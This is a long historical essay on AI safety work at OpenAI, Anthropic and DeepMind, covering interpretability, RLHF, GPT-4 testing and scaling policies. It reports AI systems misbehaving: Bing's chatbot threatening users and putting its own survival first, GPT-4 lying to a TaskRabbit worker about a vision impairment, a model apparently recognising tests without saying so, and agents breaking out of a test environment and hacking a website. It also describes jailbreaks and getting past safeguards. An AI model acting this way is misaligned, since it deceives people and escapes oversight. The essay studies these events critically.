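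The researchers also used Claude to explain the features, much as OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain neurons. Using these explanations, a language model was 74% accurate at predicting which tokens a feature promoted, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, the model kept 79% of the benefit of its MLP layer, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary.

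This is good evidence that dictionary learning worked on a one-layer model, but production models have dozens of layers. A feature in a one-layer model acts almost directly on the next-token prediction, so its effect is easy to check. That is harder in a deeper model, because later layers transform and combine what earlier ones produce. Other researchers had already found interpretable features in a six-layer model, which was encouraging, but GPT-3 has 96 layers.

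### Objections and later work

Cost was an obvious objection. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary with 100 features per neuron, for one layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. Training it might cost more than training the original model. They were still optimistic because they saw this as largely an engineering problem, of a kind AI companies are good at. But even with a complete dictionary, someone would have to understand an enormous number of features and their interactions. The researchers conceded that leaving this to AI might not be satisfactory.

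The researchers admitted choosing the features they studied most closely for being easy to analyse, so they could also be accused of cherry-picking. Jermyn's ratings address much of this concern, and Anthropic put all the features online for others to inspect. However, the ratings came from one person and left out 460 of the 4,096 features, which were never or almost never active. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 and 2022 papers on attention heads and was by then working outside Anthropic, got similar results from another one-layer model. But more than half of his features belonged to a rarely active group that he couldn't interpret.

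The criticism that the research had no proven safety use was harder to answer. None of the four papers provided a way to tell an aligned model from one that was pretending to be aligned. Bricken and colleagues suggested monitoring a model for particular features, but when DeepMind later tried to detect harmful requests this way, simpler tools did better. Anthropic had, however, called the research a risky bet and said it would change direction if other work looked more promising.

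In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from the company's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, including some that responded to deception or to security flaws in code. This was a large advance in scale, but they studied only one layer, and a model may need a feature for deception just to follow a detective story. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another Anthropic method, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. When Anthropic used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it, which is close to the problem Anthropic had described in 2023.

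Newer work questions whether dictionary learning was necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. By his account, almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were with ordinary design improvements and the same training data. He calls this a working hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that plain neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

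In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus over the past year. The team had mainly been trying to understand networks completely, but now gave more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss more problems.

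## What safety staff changed in released products

Interpretability research had little visible effect on products in these years, but other safety work reached users directly. Products are fairly good evidence of safety staff's influence, because a method usually has to satisfy people who care about deadlines and revenue before it gets into one. But the evidence is one-sided, because changes that safety staff proposed and managers refused don't appear in products.

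### GPT-3 behind a review desk

In 2020, OpenAI could do little about how GPT-3 behaved, so it controlled who used it. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that access began in June as a free two-month private beta. Before an application could go live, OpenAI asked how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. Developers could make approval more likely by having a person check the output, limiting its length or keeping the application to one topic. A tool that drafted customer-service replies for a worker to check would have been easier to approve than one that wrote unlimited posts on any subject.

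These rules slowed customers down, but GPT-3 was still widely used. By March 2021 more than 300 applications used it, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. In November OpenAI, which had earlier restricted sales for safety reasons, dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries and credited "safety progress". AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) lists some of that progress, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter and tools for monitoring applications.

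### InstructGPT becomes the default

InstructGPT is the clearest case in these years of an alignment team changing what customers received. OpenAI made it the default for paying customers on 27 January 2022, after letting them try early versions for a year. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike called this the first use of the company's alignment research in its product.

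InstructGPT was also an easy change for OpenAI to adopt, since customers liked it and the extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data used to train GPT-3. A change that made the product safer but less popular would be better evidence of the team's influence. On customers' prompts, both models rarely produced sexual or violent content or encouraged abuse, and InstructGPT was not significantly less likely to do so than GPT-3. OpenAI warned that a model trained to follow instructions might be easier to misuse, because it would follow harmful ones too. Teaching it to refuse those reliably was still an open problem, so OpenAI continued to review applications before launch.

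### ChatGPT

ChatGPT came from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, which John Schulman led, according to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley. Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that the idea grew out of WebGPT, because people who ask questions usually want to ask follow-up questions. His team started from GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022, and eventually combined the conversations the team collected with the InstructGPT data.

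The chat format helped make the model more reliable. Contractors had found it hard to judge whether a model had completed a text "in a nice or helpful way", but they had a clear idea of how a helpful robot should talk. Schulman said the resulting model behaved more consistently and was better at recognising its own limits. He was excited that fairly simple methods could reduce invented facts, which many people had considered an inherent flaw of language models.

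Safety staff seem to have had less to do with the launch itself. *The Atlantic* reported that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety functions, didn't realise that ChatGPT had come out on 30 November 2022 (quoted in Willison, 2023). Helen Toner later said that the board learned of it from Twitter. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It passed a million users in five days. Since OpenAI was already selling similar models, its staff may have seen little new to review. But if they expected so few users, any judgement they had made about the risks would have assumed too small a scale.

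### Bing threatens its users

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. It ran on a version of GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed five weeks later. Within days, users were posting alarming conversations with it. The chatbot told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, that it would probably put its own survival before his. It threatened the philosopher Seth Lazar with blackmail, then deleted the message. It told Kevin Roose, then a *New York Times* reporter, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

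Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. The limits were quick to introduce and needed no retraining.

OpenAI's staff had tested GPT-4 for months, and the company was still preparing its own release, but a version of the model was already in Microsoft's product and threatening some users. Microsoft had also tried GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that was supposed to review models before release. OpenAI's safety staff could improve a model, but they did not control when the company's main investor released it to the public.

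### Seven months of work on GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it spent six months of that time on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. More than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk tested the model for faults. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected what they looked for.

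Some testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about weapons. In some cases GPT-4 saved them several hours of research without being less accurate, although they couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI used the testers' findings to collect more training data, for example to teach the model to refuse to explain how to make dangerous chemicals.

RLHF alone left GPT-4 answering some dangerous requests and refusing some harmless ones, so OpenAI added a second source of reward. A copy of GPT-4 sorted each reply into one of a written set of categories, such as a plain refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe answer. Training then rewarded refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. An early version would not say where to find cheap cigarettes, but the released model warned about smoking and then suggested discount shops.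 OpenAI cited DeepMind's paper on Sparrow, which also used a model to judge whether replies broke written rules, as related work. DeepMind had not yet released a comparable chatbot.

| Test | GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Answering requests for forbidden content | 82% less often |
| Following OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as medical advice | 29% more often |
| Writing toxic text when continuing passages from the web | 0.73% of the time, down from 6.48% |
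| Avoiding false claims about the world | 19 percentage points better |
| Avoiding additions when told to use only a supplied text | 29 percentage points better |

These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed several of the tests itself and trained the model on the same kinds of content. GPT-4 was also a more capable model to begin with, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from safety work and how much from better original training. TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, gives a cleaner comparison because GPT-4 took it both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, it did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and afterwards it did much better. RLHF had almost no effect on GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams, which suggests that RLHF changed how the model used its knowledge more than how much knowledge it had.

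Users could still get around the refusals with "jailbreaks", requests worded to defeat the training. In one of OpenAI's before-and-after examples, the released version still wrote a veiled antisemitic sentence for someone who wanted to get past Twitter's moderators.

OpenAI also asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, to test whether GPT-4 could gain resources and copy itself without human help. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. The researchers then looked at whether such a system, given a little money and a cloud computing account, could make more money and set up more copies. They also tested the model on separate tasks, such as a phishing attack on a particular person.

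In one task, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When ARC prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gaining resources, but it had tested earlier versions and could not train them further for the task. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own training before anyone could reliably judge the risk, but released GPT-4 before ARC had done so. The tests were a real precaution, and probably an unusual one for a commercial product at the time, but passing them was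 not a strict condition for release.

OpenAI's report also contains a rare record of an option the company did not take. OpenAI was worried that GPT-4 would accelerate competition and lower safety standards, so it asked forecasters with good track records how different release plans would affect this. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that acceleration, as would a quieter announcement. OpenAI released the model in March. The report does not say whether any employee argued for the longer delay, or why OpenAI did not wait. That OpenAI commissioned and published a forecast that counted against its own timetable suggests it was not indifferent to the problem.

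### The chatbots that stayed in the laboratory

Anthropic had kept Claude for safety research since the spring of 2022, well before ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 Anthropic cited this as an example of its caution in demonstrating frontier capabilities, even when the methods behind them are not published. It began to deploy Claude once the gap with the best public systems had narrowed, and released it on the same day as GPT-4.

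Anthropic's stated reason for holding Claude back was concern about what a release would show the rest of the industry, not about the harm Claude might do to its users. Releasing it in the summer of 2022 might have started the rush to build chatbots a few months earlier. On that reasoning, most of the benefit of waiting ended when ChatGPT came out. The decision is some evidence that safety concerns could outweigh an obvious commercial opportunity at Anthropic, though the company was young and still expected to concentrate on research.

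DeepMind held back Sparrow in September 2022 because of its remaining flaws. Such restraint could not keep chatbots from the public for long, because only one competitor had to release one.

### Was RLHF safety research?

Most of the safety improvements in these products, and much of their appeal, depended on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People worried about AI risk have since argued about whether the researchers who developed RLHF made AI safer or mainly made it easier to sell.

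Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that RLHF did count as safety research. It said its work on Constitutional AI, automated red teaming and debate would have been impossible without RLHF. It also argued that better-behaved models could help with alignment research, and that AI developers would have a reason to invest in alignment if it made models more valuable. The first point is well supported, because Constitutional AI also uses reward models and reinforcement learning. But whatever makes safety work profitable also brings more money into building AI.

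In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He had wanted to study harder problems, such as supervising systems whose actions people can't evaluate, and most proposed solutions also required a model to learn from expensive human judgements. He thought researchers had to get the simple version working first, because otherwise few people would take an interest in its deeper faults.

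He did not think RLHF was "automatically" alignment research. To count, a project had to address an important failure. He also conceded that debate, and methods that break a task into parts, needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected before they started working. He thought the strongest argument against his work was that researchers could have waited for larger models, when others would have developed RLHF anyway.

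A critic who replied to Christiano thought the harm had been far greater. The critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic also argued that earlier chatbots had failed commercially because they said offensive things, and that RLHF let companies prevent this. If so, the same work that made the model safer also made it possible to sell.

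Christiano answered that GPT-3.5 was a much better model than GPT-3 even before RLHF. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to a convenient chat interface and to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on good example conversations would have had nearly the same effect. As evidence, he cited two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained with RLHF and the other only by imitating good answers. He thought the difference between them was modest. Another reader objected that ordinary tests of this kind reveal little about how well a model resists thousands of people trying to make it misbehave.

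The critic thought that Bing's chatbot had settled the point, because it had behaved much worse than ChatGPT and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. Someone else pointed out that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that even older models trained without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly. The chatbot also read web pages, which let users plant text for it to find.

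Schulman, who was in a better position to know than the critic or Christiano, told Patel in 2024 that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. But he said a single round of training on human-written conversations would not have been enough. People would have had to correct the model's own answers over several rounds, which he said "looks a bit more like RL". This suggests that ChatGPT required repeated human feedback on the model's output, but not a particular algorithm. The critic therefore seems right that such feedback mattered to the product, and Christiano seems right that companies had more than one way to use it.

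Christiano and the critic also estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Christiano thought his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up its arrival by a few days. Both made clear that these were rough guesses, but they disagreed less than the tone of their argument might suggest.

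How much OpenAI's research sped up the arrival of chatbots like ChatGPT depends on when competitors would have built one without it. Claude and Sparrow both used human feedback before ChatGPT came out, but neither is independent evidence of what the industry would have done without the small group that worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Dario Amodei had managed Christiano's first RLHF project there before co-founding Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving had led OpenAI's early work on applying it to language models before joining DeepMind. Google's chatbot LaMDA did not use RLHF in early 2022, and Schulman thought its published examples were more entertaining than useful. Google's internal plans from that year would be more informative than any of these products, especially if they gave a release date and the reasons for waiting.

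Knowing the exact date would not settle the disagreement about how much the lost time mattered. Christiano expected most useful safety research to happen once AI systems were close to being dangerous, because researchers could then study the failures they feared. On that view, losing a few weeks in 2022 mattered little. The critic also worried about bringing Microsoft and Google into a race, since he considered them less careful than the existing AI laboratories and thought their involvement would make regulation harder.

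## Anthropic's March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023, six days before it released Claude. The statement gave the company's reasons for building powerful AI despite fearing it, which it needed to explain if its safety methods also made AI easier to sell. Until then, Anthropic had mostly published research and written little about its strategy. The statement contains several promises that outsiders can compare with what the company did later. It is weaker evidence of how Anthropic's leaders made decisions, because the company was about to launch its first product and had good reason to explain why this fitted its mission.

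### Why a safety company would build frontier models

Anthropic began its argument by stating that the computing power going into the largest models had grown tenfold a year, which means it doubled about every three and a half months. Scaling laws suggested that more computing power would keep producing better models. AI had also made progress on logical reasoning and on handling images as well as text, both of which had seemed in 2019 as if they might prove too hard. Training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so companies could afford to spend much more.

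A footnote gives the numbers:

| Period | Growth in computing power used for training |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About 250 times |
| GPT-3 to the best models of 2023 | About 50 times |
| The following five years (forecast) | About 1,000 times |

A thousandfold increase in five years is about fourfold a year, so Anthropic was assuming that growth would slow. It also left out improvements in algorithms. The weak point is the inference from computing power to ability. Under the scaling law that four of Anthropic's founders had published in 2020, 250 times as much computing power cuts a model's loss by about 24%, and 1,000 times as much cuts it by about 29%. The formula doesn't predict what a model with 29% less loss can do. Anthropic admitted that it was relying on intuition for this. Many of its staff had seen how much changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and felt that a larger jump in computing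 power could bring human-level performance on most tasks.

Anthropic concluded that the publicly known facts supported a "greater than 10%" chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. It also wrote that its general picture of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong, but that its judgment might be biased by working on AI. The rest of its argument depends only on the 10% figure, since a 10% chance of something this important would justify a lot of preparation.

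The next premise is that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave well. People supervising an AI more capable than themselves would be like chess novices, who can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Rapid progress could also disrupt jobs and the balance of power between countries, and competition might lead companies or governments to use systems they couldn't trust.

Anthropic then argued that safety researchers needed frontier models. It said that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. It also said that methods such as Constitutional AI and debate worked only on large models, and that researchers had to see how each method changed as models grew. Its last reason was that if large models turned out to be dangerous, proving it would require large models. Anthropic's own research gives the argument some support, since RLHF had made its small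 models worse at standard tests but not its large ones. However, its researchers had discovered induction heads and studied superposition in tiny networks, so a good deal of safety research didn't need a frontier model.

The last step in Anthropic's argument is that a safety-minded company had to build the models itself. Anthropic said paid access to someone else's model wasn't enough, because interpretability and further training require the model's internal parts. Building models would also teach a company how to put safety research into real systems quickly. This step is the weakest, because another developer could in principle give outsiders deeper access. It also justifies only staying fairly close to the frontier. Anthropic wrote that it must make "every effort" to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying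 systems far behind the best.

### Three scenarios

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment would be. It described three possibilities and what it would do in each.

| Scenario | What is true | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient. The main risks are misuse, bias, automation and shifts in international power | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce present harms and perhaps help policymakers |
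| Intermediate | AI could cause a catastrophe, but enough scientific work can prevent it | Identify the risks, find safe training methods and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and sound the alarm, so that the world can prevent dangerous AI |

Anthropic expected to make progress in the easier intermediate cases by improving methods like Constitutional AI, and thought interpretability might be the most promising approach in the harder ones. It also described a "near-pessimistic" case, in which people might have to halt AI progress while they worked on safety.

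Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed, because a model that behaved well could be safe or could be hiding its aims. The company therefore said it would act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who says a system is safe, but Anthropic did not say what evidence would be sufficient or who would decide.

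### Three kinds of research and six directions

Anthropic also divided its own research into capabilities research and two kinds of alignment research. *Alignment capabilities* research developed methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless, such as RLHF and Constitutional AI. *Alignment science* tested whether those methods worked, through interpretability, red teaming and similar studies. If alignment proved nearly impossible, alignment science would be the basis for arguing that AI development should stop.

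Anthropic generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress elsewhere. When Anthropic posted a summary of the statement on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI risk, one reader thought this policy was too simple, since alignment research such as RLHF could also speed up capabilities. The reader added that even interpretability research could do so, and pointed out that the paper on Hyena, a faster alternative to the transformer, had credited it as an inspiration. An Anthropic employee replied that the company treated no research area as automatically safe to publish, and had a formal review for difficult cases.

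The statement listed six research directions:

- **Mechanistic interpretability**
- **Scalable oversight**
- **Process-oriented learning**
- **Understanding generalization**, including tracing a model's behaviour to its training text
- **Testing for dangerous failure modes**
- **Societal impacts and evaluations**

Anthropic planned to study dangerous failures by deliberately training traits such as deception into small models, then measuring how the traits changed with model size. It did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm.

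*Process-oriented learning* applies process supervision to any kind of task. Anthropic compared it to learning from an expert coach, who corrects a student's technique even when the score doesn't matter. An AI rewarded only for increasing a company's profits, for example, may learn to commit fraud that nobody notices. Training could instead reward each step that an accountant can understand and approve, so fraud would be rewarded only if it fooled the accountant.

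Anthropic expected that people would continue to understand what the system was doing, because it would have to justify each step to them. The system would not be rewarded for succeeding in harmful or incomprehensible ways. Training would also discourage it from deceiving people or gathering resources, since human supervisors, or models standing in for them, would penalize those steps. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising way to train safe systems "up to and somewhat beyond" human ability. Kaplan repeated the claim to US senators that December.

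Process supervision worked better than outcome supervision in OpenAI's maths experiments but not in DeepMind's. One LessWrong reader doubted that people could break their own work into steps clearly enough to teach it, arguing that companies can't get practical results by following written process standards to the letter. A system limited to steps that people understand must also give up any better strategy that they can't follow.

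Another reader thought the plans neglected *inner alignment*, whether a trained system adopts the goal its designers rewarded. Ethan Perez replied that his colleagues were building small deceptive models to study it, testing whether models could detect that they were in training, and checking whether a model's written reasoning reveals how it solves a task.

### Objections in 2023

Andy Matuschak called the statement "awfully unpersuasive" in *Anthropic*, a page of notes from April 2023. His main complaint was that it did not discuss incentives. He argued that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would be under great pressure to go faster, so any claim that they would resist it needed a much longer defence. Anthropic had written that its worries about acceleration shaped its corporate governance and hiring, but did not explain how.

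Matuschak also quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka thought the plan amounted to "we are the good guys", and that everything depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders. Without that trust, he thought, Anthropic was just another competitor in an arms race. He felt only slightly better able to judge the leaders' character than that of the people who had run FTX, the bankrupt exchange whose founder had led Anthropic's second funding round.

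Some of Matuschak's other objections have partial answers. He thought Anthropic had ignored "bad people doing bad things", but the statement briefly mentions deliberate misuse, and Anthropic's safety policy later that year covered it properly. He also asked how Anthropic would deal with governments. Jack Clark, by then head of Anthropic's policy team, wrote on LessWrong that his team briefed any policymakers who asked and told them about the dangers of Anthropic's own models. He recalled once getting past Claude's safeguards in a demonstration for members of Congress, so that it went along with a question about making rabies airborne.

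Readers on LessWrong worried most about a race with OpenAI. One had heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities but not lead, and wondered whether releasing Claude fitted that plan. Another thought Anthropic deserved credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. A sceptic replied that OpenAI staff had heard about Claude anyway, and guessed, with about 30% confidence, that a Claude demonstration was a large part of why OpenAI made ChatGPT. John Schulman's account that ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT counts against the idea having come from Claude, but rumours about Claude could still have affected when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

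Others asked how likely Anthropic thought each scenario was. An employee declined to give official probabilities but wrote that staff views averaged to something like "a uniform prior", meaning no scenario was much more likely than another. The employee called a 33% chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying", and wrote that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario. Even so, Anthropic was putting more effort into the easier scenarios, where it thought research might raise the chance of success from, say, 20% to 30%.

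One critic answered that this let Anthropic justify scaling against any objection, because it could always appeal to a different scenario. The critic also pointed out that actions that suit one scenario can be harmful in another. A company can divide its researchers among the scenarios, but it has to either train a frontier model or not. If building such a model improved the odds by 10 percentage points in the intermediate scenario, but worsened them by 10 points in an equally likely near-pessimistic one by leaving less time, the gain and the loss would cancel out. So the case for scaling depends on numbers that Anthropic had not given.

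A pessimistic world that looked optimistic was a harder problem still. The employee said Anthropic's first aim in such a world was to recognise it. Researchers might notice a model trying to deceive people before it could do so well, or see deception develop in small models under weak supervision. Anthropic expected dangerous changes to be somewhat gradual, since even apparently sudden ones usually took a tenfold increase in computing power, but it did not rule out faster ones.

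The critic was not reassured, because Anthropic had reported in one of its own papers that models went from almost no success at three-digit addition to 80% with a slight increase in size. If nobody could predict such jumps, the critic argued, Anthropic should stop scaling and work out exactly what had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The critic thus accepted that safety research needs experiments, but not that it needs ever larger models.

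In 2026, another reader called this a missed opportunity, because the abilities that new models gain are now much harder to define and measure. Amodei (2026) disagreed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. He compared studying them to prevent such problems to studying human psychology in bacteria. His argument fits Anthropic's claim that the worst problems would appear only in more capable systems, but it is a weaker answer to the critic, who wanted to understand how abilities emerge and could have studied that in models that were not yet dangerous.

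### Promises kept, changed and dropped

In the statement, Anthropic promised to do two things "in the near future". One was to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. It kept this promise in September 2023 by publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy. Kaplan told the senators that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind.

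Anthropic later weakened that commitment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces nine criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One is that the policy's third version dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei did not deny the change, but defended it as necessary for flexibility. A commitment that a company can revise when it becomes inconvenient protects outsiders much less than the 2023 wording suggested.

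Anthropic's other promise was to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. It went further in September 2026, when it committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, including desks and company laptops (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). Some evaluators had begun work by November.

Anthropic's attitude to leading the field changed most. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that the company at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see advancing it as desirable. Zarkesh joined only in October 2024, so he did not see the early stages, but his account matches what the LessWrong reader had heard in 2023. He still thinks the founders were sincere, but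 he believes their conviction that Anthropic would do more good than its rivals made it easy to justify compromises that kept it ahead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic can better raise the whole industry's standards if it is ahead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In 2023 the company had mainly argued that it needed frontier models for research. Amodei's newer argument about influence gives Anthropic a reason to lead, which the research argument did not.

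His evidence comes largely from recruiting. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. This is a belated answer to Matuschak's question about why other companies would pay attention. His account is hard to check, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job.

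### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the least sensible people had dominated discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024 and had demanded extreme actions without evidence to justify them. By September he was himself calling for companies to slow down. Anthropic had made a similar call in June, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had since signed a petition asking the US government to help control the pace of AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

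Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a feedback loop that Anthropic had predicted in 2023. The second was that OpenAI had disclosed in July that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed outside evaluators at every leading company, limits agreed on by companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments.

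Altman and Musk quickly expressed support. President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China and called its premise a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026). In November Amodei went further and proposed legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believed that people could build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This nearly reverses the rule of 2023, when Anthropic promised to act as though the problem might be unsolvable until it had evidence that it wasn't. In his defence, he was publicising the danger and asking governments to act, which was much of what Anthropic had promised to do in the worse scenarios. He also argued that authoritarian states would carry on if democratic ones stopped.

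Critics doubted that Anthropic was the right company to lead a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) was unsure whether it is moral to build such a technology on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he had no doubt that anyone who does so must try everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and he thought Anthropic had not.

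CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to pause for alignment research. Amodei had argued for something similar at OpenAI in 2020, when he wanted to build GPT-3 quickly and use the lead to make it safe. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time for research, but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

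Amodei replied to Calvin that Anthropic had repeatedly accepted commercial costs for safety, for example by supporting a California AI safety law, using strict filters against biological weapons and delaying its Mythos model. He conceded that the company had made mistakes. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks circumstances forced some of the decisions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he objects that a company trying to lead on both safety and capabilities pushes its rivals to compete on both. He also cites Amodei's admission that Anthropic could raise safety standards without being the leading company, though Amodei thinks it would have less influence.

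## The first written conditions for training and releasing models

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each set out for the first time what would make them stop training a model or hold back its release. Neither let its safety staff make that decision on their own. OpenAI's safety staff could test a model and recommend a delay, but the chief executive decided, and the board could reverse his decision. Anthropic promised to pause whenever a model crossed certain thresholds before the safeguards were ready, but its board could change the rules. The documents are good evidence of who held formal authority, but weaker evidence of what either company would do when a rule became expensive to follow, because neither reported a model over its limits that year.

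### DeepMind's proposal and the White House commitments

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) proposed that developers use tests for dangerous abilities to guide decisions about training and release. DeepMind researchers led the paper, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had tested GPT-4. The paper defined "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

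"Model evaluation for extreme risks" listed nine dangerous abilities, including deception, cyberattacks, help with weapons and self-copying. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if the model's abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued the wrong goals. This makes sense because it is harder to test what a model tends to do than what it can do.

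Shevlane and colleagues recommended that companies treat worrying test results as a reason to delay or pause training, and avoid promising customers or investors firm release dates. They also suggested a testing group that was independent of the model's developers and reported directly to the company's leaders. These were only recommendations, and DeepMind did not publish its own framework until May 2024, five months after Google released the first Gemini models.

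In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) from theft, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the others already on the market. The commitments didn't prevent a company from releasing a model that did badly in testing, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

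### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, as it had promised in March. ARC first suggested policies of this kind, and Anthropic described itself as the first major AI company to publish one. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

A chess program would be ASL-1 because it posed no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2 because the model could sometimes provide information about biological weapons that a search engine couldn't, but too unreliably to be much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4, but promised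 to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model.

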